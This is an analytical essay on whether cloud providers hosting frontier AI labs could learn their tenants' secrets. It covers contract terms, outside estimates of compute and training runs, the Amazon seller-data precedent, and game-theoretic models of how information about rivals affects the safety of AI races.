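*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) described the rights of Microsoft, which also develops AI, to OpenAI's research, defining research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". The rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, so Microsoft was entitled to see unreleased models as well as the methods behind them. These rights would last until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The definition of research excluded architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, but Microsoft kept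 its rights to those separately.

The October revision also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The agreement had previously prohibited this, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, the resulting models would be subject to a compute limit well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. The companies clearly expected that Microsoft might use OpenAI's work to build a competing model, and the agreement allows this within the limit.

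In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft published a joint statement that the two companies' intellectual property relationship was unchanged. They amended it two months later, at least the third revision since the start of 2025 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the new terms in the same words. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

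The April announcement doesn't mention research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has a right to them. Under the announced terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 regardless of its technology's progress, and Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. If so, a panel can no longer end the research rights early, and they may run through 2030. The companies may also have narrowed or dropped those rights without announcing it. Whether Microsoft still has them matters more now that it is developing its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) reported in June in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

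Even a provider with a right to a lab's methods may have trouble getting them. In March 2025 The Information described a dispute about o1, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reportedly complained on a video call in autumn 2024 that OpenAI hadn't given Microsoft documentation of how it had done this. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. If the account is right, hosting OpenAI's work hadn't given Suleyman's team the method. The limits of telemetry would explain that, but Microsoft's cloud staff may instead have known more than they passed on.

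### Do providers have good reasons to behave?

A provider misuses a tenant's information by using it for a purpose the tenant didn't agree to. For example, if a tenant supplied confidential forecasts only so that the provider could build a data centre, the provider would misuse them by passing them to the team building a competing model. Training on a partner's outputs with permission is not misuse, even if the partner later regrets the deal.

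The temptation is greater because misuse is hard to detect, especially when the information concerns timing and scale. Someone who copies weights or code may leave a record in the access logs, but an executive who brings forward a product launch after hearing that a tenant's run has finished leaves no such record and could always give another reason for the decision.

The same executives may oversee the provider's own models and also have good reason to see a tenant's plans. FTC staff say it is an open question how providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI development teams. One provider said publicly that separate teams handled its investment in a lab and the lab's cloud contract, but internal documents suggested to staff that more than one of the companies saw investment and cloud spending as linked. This is a reason to be careful with assurances about separate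 teams, though it isn't evidence that anyone passed on a tenant's secrets.

Rental income gives a provider an obvious reason not to cheat. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including shared revenue, in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the next quarter it earned about $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its total revenue (24matins, 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*). A lab that caught its provider cheating could place its next order elsewhere, although moving is slow and costly. Providers will probably have many more orders to lose. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company to need more compute than it has already committed to buy.

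But a shortage of chips weakens this threat. One provider in the FTC study saw little risk in building infrastructure for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. SpaceX gave investors a similar assurance about Anthropic's machines. If a tenant left, a provider with other customers waiting would lose a prestigious client, but it could soon put the chips back to use.

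A large cloud company might lose more from damage to its reputation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google store confidential data for a huge number of businesses, including many that compete with them in retail, software or advertising. A proven case of spying on one tenant would give all those customers a reason to reconsider. SpaceX has only a handful of known tenants, so it has less of a reputation as a landlord to protect, though each tenant pays it a lot.

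A provider that owns shares in its tenant also has money to lose if the tenant does badly. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

How much restraint comes from a stake depends on its size. Suppose a provider owns 27% of its tenant, and misusing a secret would move $1 billion of value from the tenant to the provider. The provider would gain $1 billion and lose $270 million on its shares, so it would still be $730 million ahead. More generally, if misuse brings the provider a gain *G* and costs the tenant a loss *L*, a provider with a share *s* comes out ahead whenever

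*G* > *s* × *L* + expected penalties

The provider's expected penalties are lost rent, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, multiplied by the chance of discovery. With *s* at 0.27 and no chance of discovery, misuse is unprofitable only when the tenant loses more than 3.7 times what the provider gains. Equity therefore discourages a provider from ruining its tenant, but discourages it much less from taking a modest advantage.

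Stealing a tenant's weights seems unwise for a large cloud company, since it risks an enormous business and may leave evidence. The company risks much less if it lets what it knows about a tenant's growth or timing influence its own plans. If misuse happens, this is probably the more common kind.

### Amazon and its marketplace sellers

The closest precedent is in online retail. Amazon sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs for independent sellers, so it has detailed records of its competitors' sales. In April 2020, after interviewing more than 20 former employees, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon staff had used data about independent sellers when developing own-brand products. One example was data about a car-boot organiser made by a small company called Fortem. Amazon said its policy prohibited staff from using non-public data about individual sellers to decide which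 own-brand products to launch, and it opened an internal investigation.

In 2019 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating Amazon's use of sellers' data. In November 2020 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using large amounts of this data in its automated systems and strategic decisions. The data included the number of units ordered and shipped, sellers' revenue, and the number of visits to their offers. Amazon disputed the Commission's view.

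The case ended in December 2022 without a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon made a legally binding commitment not to use non-public data about independent sellers' marketplace activity in its competing retail business. This applies to its employees and automated tools, and to all the products it sells, including its own brands. The data commitment lasts five years, and an independent trustee monitors compliance.

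Amazon obtained the data by running the service, as a cloud provider does with telemetry. If the Journal's account is right, an internal policy didn't stop employees from using it. But an AI lab with a contract worth tens of billions of dollars has far more bargaining power than a company selling car-boot organisers. Amazon can also see directly from a seller's figures which products are worth copying, whereas a cloud provider can learn very little about how to build a model from the power draw of its training run. The precedent is more relevant to the platforms where providers can see which labs' models their customers prefer.

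FTC staff read many internal documents, and their published findings include no example of a provider using telemetry from a partner's training runs to compete with that partner. Staff note that providers may learn about their AI customers by monitoring them, and give usage figures as an example. But the FTC's orders covered agreements and strategy, not who inside a provider could read its machine records, and the redactions may hide relevant passages. The companies' documents also end in September 2024, more than a year and a half before Anthropic leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

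## How much could a rival learn without hosting the run?

A competitor that hosts nothing can measure many large AI data centres from outside, and can estimate OpenAI's or Anthropic's total compute to within about 50%. Its estimates for individual training runs are much less accurate. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind its models, an error that a company hosting the training could have avoided. But Anthropic also attributed most recent progress to better algorithms, and a competitor can learn very little about those from the size of a run.

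### Data centres

A building that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures such sites. Satellite images show cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. Images taken over time show when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install the cooling. Local permits often give the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints.

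Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then subtracts an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

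Epoch AI needs to know the type of chip to convert power into compute, and it usually infers this from what the owner was buying at the time. By its figures, 100 megawatts of computing equipment built around Nvidia's GB200 would contain about 48,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 121,000 H100s.

Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate. In practice, the method's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of the best available reference values, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the 100-megawatt example, that is a range of 86,000 to 169,000 H100-equivalents. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method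 doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI's public database covered about 46% of the world's operating AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Competitors can also pay for analysis. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data centre model that also relies on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

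None of this reliably identifies the tenant. Because rental agreements are often secret, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, while the provider always knows.

### A lab's total compute

Securities filings provide some of that missing information. In early 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave reported that two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of its roughly $2 billion in quarterly revenue, and that no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the two as Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was therefore paying at most about $800 million a year. That is roughly a third of the contract's full rate, so CoreWeave had evidently not yet delivered most of Meta's capacity.

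Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on the 1.9 gigawatts that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

The Anthropic estimate is 1.19 million, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. It relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI, a direct competitor, isn't one of Anthropic's providers, so it made its own estimate without hosting anything. Epoch AI allows for extra error because OpenAI may be biased. It also notes that Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did in 2025, although the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

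Anthropic's spending has since become much easier to follow. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Individual training runs

For an ordinary language model, outsiders can estimate the compute of the long first stage of training with a simple formula:

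operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models the formula counts only these "active" weights.

The leading labs rarely publish either number. Epoch AI says it has limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations. The trend in Epoch AI's data implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

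Prices offer another clue, since a model with more active weights costs more to run. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of reasoning in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active weights, partly by checking what profit margin this would imply at Anthropic's prices. He also assumed 120 training tokens per active weight, or 78 trillion tokens in all. The formula then gives:

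6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. These totals include both the first stage of training and reinforcement learning.

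Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

After Kaplan's post, Nesov lowered his guess for Opus 4 to about 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per weight, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. He now thinks the training took the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. He reached this estimate partly by changing his assumptions about the number format used in training and how efficiently the chips serve customers. Kaplan's figure rules out the old estimate for any model it covers, but a different set of changes might fit it just as well, so outsiders can't tell from it which assumption was wrong.

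It doesn't cover every model, either. Nesov notes that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan's correction also isn't evidence against Epoch AI's estimates of total capacity, because a lab's total compute puts almost no limit on the size of one run. It would have been badly wrong to assume that a lab with 1.19 million H100-equivalents must be training enormous models. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days.

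A provider hosting one of these runs could probably have made a closer estimate than Nesov's, though it would still have been rough. For example, if its records showed only 25,000 chips working together, it could have rejected an estimate that required 50,000 for the same period.

The labs evidently think such figures are useful to competitors. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that publishing Anthropic's figures puts it at some competitive disadvantage. Publication also reduces a provider's advantage, since every competitor can now make the same correction.

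### Why the size of a run reveals less about the model

Kaplan's explanation for the low figures makes them less useful to a competitor. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains, so total training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research.

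*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) shows how much training efficiency can change while the size of a run stays the same. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the relative gains may be different at the frontier. If data matters nearly as much in frontier runs, the most valuable part of a tenant's run is its training data, which a provider doesn't normally see.

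A rough calculation shows how much this reduces the value of hosting. Suppose a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods. If an outsider knows each to within a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, it knows effective compute to within a factor of about 4.7. A provider that knows the number of operations to within a factor of 1.3, but knows no more than the outsider about efficiency, still knows effective compute only to within a factor of about 3.1. These error ranges are invented, but a threefold gap in efficiency is plausible, since Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 were worth about that much.

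Compute in general is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling research compute while labour stays the same would speed up progress by about 37%.

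If that is roughly right, a competitor should care more about how much compute a lab devotes to research than about the size of its largest run. A provider might learn some of this by distinguishing training from serving on its own machines. But research is spread over several sites, and Anthropic has started to publish figures itself, including how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

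### Released models, unreleased models and recruits

Once a lab releases a model, competitors can test it directly. Epoch AI, for example, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Competitors don't need power readings to find out how good a public model is, so any advantage from hosting has to come before release.

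That period can last for months. 机器之心 reproduces Anthropic's scores on its in-house version of the index, where Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. An internal model from September, still unreleased in early December, scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3. Anthropic's provider might have noticed the September model being trained, but it couldn't have learned the score, which is now public, from its telemetry. OpenAI has also published a measurement of an unreleased model, so competitors sometimes learn more from a lab's voluntary disclosures than a provider could infer.

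Recruitment could reveal much more about methods. A researcher from the right team may know a model's architecture, which data helped and which experiments failed, and could easily reveal more about the architecture than years of power readings. According to Epoch AI, Meta hired AI researchers from competitors in 2025 and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data startup. Former employees generally still have a duty to keep trade secrets, and there is little public evidence of how much they pass on.

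The table compares what a rival could learn as an outsider, as a host that only rents out machines, and as a partner that also has a contractual right to information. The partner column is based on the FTC's study and Microsoft's published terms with OpenAI, so other partners may receive less.

| | Outsider | Host | Contractual partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Site capacity, usually within a factor of 1.4; single runs much less reliably | Exact chips and hours on its own site; an upper limit on any run there | Forecasts of the lab's future computing needs |
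| Timing | Construction progress and public announcements | When heavy use starts and stops, but not always why | Advance notice of some launches and major decisions |
| Architecture | Publications, guesses from prices, and whatever recruits disclose | Probably little beyond the general type of model | Specifications and development methods |
| Capability | Direct tests after release; earlier only if the lab publishes results | Little more than an outsider | Sometimes access to unreleased models |

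## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

Knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous or safer, depending on what the labs learn. In the best-known models, the danger is greatest when a small lead decides the race and two labs learn that they are nearly level. Knowing makes the race safer when labs learn that one of them is far ahead, or that a rival they thought was far ahead is not. There is little evidence about how real companies respond, and none of the models below covers a compute provider that can watch its tenant without being watched in return.

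### A race in which safety costs speed

In the standard model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

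Only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team therefore doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

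Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For each condition they calculate the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

### Two teams with full information

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the other team overtake. To win, the laggard would have to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. The laggard has no reason to overtake once the two options are equal:

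*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ / *e*

The leader's safety level is therefore the capability gap divided by the enmity, with a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The laggard could overtake only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could overtake at just under 0.3 and would prefer to do so. A gap of 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8, so doubling the gap cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution.

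Extra competitors increase the danger because they shrink the leader's lead. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is a third of the range of capabilities when there are two teams, and a sixth when there are five.

### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

To compare the three conditions, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a number μ. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams when μ is 1, but only a quarter of that difference when μ is 4.

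When two teams know nothing about capabilities, each has an even chance of winning. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *s* × *e* × ε/μ. The expected loss is ε/2, because the team would have won anyway half the time, and its AI is now less safe. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(2*e*), again capped at 1.

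When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | μ | No team's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
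| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The table is useful for comparing columns, not for forecasting. The percentages are high partly because, in the model, a complete lack of precautions makes disaster certain.

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Labs today know far more about their own capabilities, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

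In the model, whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous depends on the enmity between teams and on μ, which measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams that know only their own capability rarely take risks, because a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When everyone's capability is known, strong teams also take risks if they are close together, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, full information is safer when μ is below about 1.7 and more dangerous above that. At maximum enmity, full information is never safer.

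The first row of the table shows that Armstrong and colleagues overstate their model's result when they conclude that the more teams know about one another, the greater the danger.

### Revealing positions and passing on know-how

A leak can tell a rival where a lab stands, or it can help the rival catch up. The model treats these very differently. Take a leader with a capability of 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5:

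| Laggard's capability | Gap | Leader's safety if each knows only its own capability | Leader's safety if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

Revealing positions moves the race from the third column to the fourth. This makes the leader safer when the gap is 0.4, because it learns that it has room for precautions, but much less safe when the gap is 0.2. At this level of enmity, revealing positions has no effect on the leader's safety when the gap is a third of the leader's capability.

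Leaked know-how moves the race from the top row to the bottom one. If both teams know where they stand, and a leak raises the trailing team's capability from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety halves and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. If the leader never finds out about the leak, it keeps its safety at 0.67, because it bases that choice only on its own capability.

For compute providers, this distinction roughly matches the difference between hosting a lab and partnering with it. Hosting gives the provider telemetry, which is closer to revealing the lab's position, while a partnership can include a contractual right to the lab's training methods, which transfers know-how. The model predicts less safety if the partner receiving those methods is behind, because the gap narrows, and more if it is already ahead, because the gap widens.

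A narrower gap between rivals can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up is dangerous. When they are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk because a desperate laggard may gamble, according to a summary of an earlier version of that work in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

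Rivals can also share know-how deliberately as part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. This argument doesn't apply to a provider that quietly picks up a tenant's methods, because the provider gives up nothing in exchange.

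### Races that a small lead doesn't decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states racing to develop military technology, add luck. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*m* *k*₁) / (e^(*m* *k*₁) + e^(*m* *k*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

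Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous depends partly on how much luck affects who wins. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when *m*, which is lower when luck matters more, is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. Close rivals who can see each other's capability cut corners because a slight advantage in score would win them the race. Once luck can overturn a slight advantage, cutting corners gains them much less, and both quickly become more careful. Teams that can't see each other become careful more slowly as luck matters more, because a good deal of their risk comes from weak teams that don't know how far behind they are.

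The early history of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it drastically increased funding and became more secretive. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a race is safer with openness early on and secrecy near the end.

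It is hard to say which stage AI has reached. Several labs sell competing frontier models, so a small lead evidently doesn't win the whole market. But a lab that expects the first system of some kind to give its owner a lasting advantage would see the race as much more decisive, even if it is wrong. Safety depends on how decisive the labs believe the race is, and nobody seems to have measured that.

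### Racing against a rival who isn't ahead

Secrecy can speed up a race if it lets a lab overestimate a rival's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example is the intercontinental missile. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States, thinking it was behind, built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

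Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the US missile build-up by credibly showing how few missiles it had. But the United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, after it knew how small the Soviet arsenal was. Overestimating that arsenal may explain why the build-up started, but it can't explain most of the build-up's size.

The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a race begun on a mistaken belief about a rival can continue for other reasons. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet, according to a history that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

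Mistakes about a rival's progress can also calm a race. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had put little priority on speed. Sputnik corrected that view, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme assembled its first weapon in 1979 without setting off a regional race, because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, but they show that both kinds of error are possible.

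AI labs have had at least one opportunity to repeat the missile mistake of racing against an overestimated rival. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind most of Anthropic's models until the company corrected the estimates in December 2026. A competitor that believed those estimates might have thought it needed much larger training runs to keep up. There is no evidence that any lab drew this conclusion.

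### Secrecy and the timing of a release

Economists have studied the related question of when a firm should stop improving an invention and release it. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) consider two firms whose inventions improve by random steps. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. Waiting may produce a better invention, but the other firm might patent first.

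If two firms can see each other's progress, neither waits long to patent. A firm that fears its rival will patent soon will settle for a weaker invention, which leads the rival to lower its own standard, and so on. Secrecy interrupts this process because neither firm knows whether the other is close to patenting. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the race lasts longer on average when progress is secret.

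Even when progress is secret, firms still fear being beaten. The longer a race goes on, the more likely the other firm has something nearly ready. So each firm accepts weaker inventions as time passes, even if it has learned nothing new. A lab that has heard nothing from a competitor for a year might reason the same way and bring its own release forward.

In two later models, secrecy can relieve the pressure to move first. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, find that private information tends to reduce the value competitors waste trying to move first. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, give another reason to wait. If two firms privately investigate the same risky project and one hasn't invested, the other wants more evidence before going ahead, because its rival may have found a problem. However, *Private Information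 Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) notes that secrecy may also leave a firm unaware that it has fallen behind, or still working after a competitor has silently given up.

These models describe when firms act, not how careful they are. An earlier release is more dangerous only if the lab would have used the extra time for testing or other precautions. A lab would probably use some of the time that way, but it might also use it to make the model more capable.

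The evidence is suggestive at best. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that firms began patenting faster from the mid-1980s, as industrial espionage became easier, but changes in patent law could also explain this. Evidence from the pharmaceutical industry is more direct. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite research by Krieger, who found in 2021 that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after seeing a competitor abandon one based on similar technology, even though they then had less competition. Firms evidently learn from a rival's decisions whether an approach is promising and how fast they need to go.

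### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

A lab may care less about how good its rival's model is than about whether the rival would slow down if the lab did. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a slowdown if their competitors joined in, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. In the paper's model, two firms advance a technology, and each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop permanently at any time.

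If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If the rival sees it only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, stopping first may never be worthwhile. In one possible equilibrium, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

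The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is more tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that choose their speed continuously and can change it later. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a constant rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms can cooperate by "pacing", which means advancing at the same rate as safety.

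Here the firms can see each other's models only after a lag *L*, when they are deployed. If one firm secretly goes at full speed while the other keeps to the pace of safety progress, it gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before the other notices, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If *g* is one half and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The lag affects cooperation only at intermediate levels of danger, where pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. At lower levels the firms race whatever the lag, and at higher levels they can pace with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the labs could shorten the lag.

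This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the firms are learning different things. Knowing how far along a rival is can start a close race, while knowing what the rival is doing lets a firm answer restraint with restraint. Telemetry can help show whether a tenant has stopped large training runs on the provider's machines.

### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

The 2013 model assumes a single winner, so it most resembles a race to a decisive breakthrough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, nobody wins outright. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises, which is more like the present market. Racing can still be an equilibrium in this model, so firms can race even without a winner-takes-all prize.

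The losing lab's safety may matter too, since it may also run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

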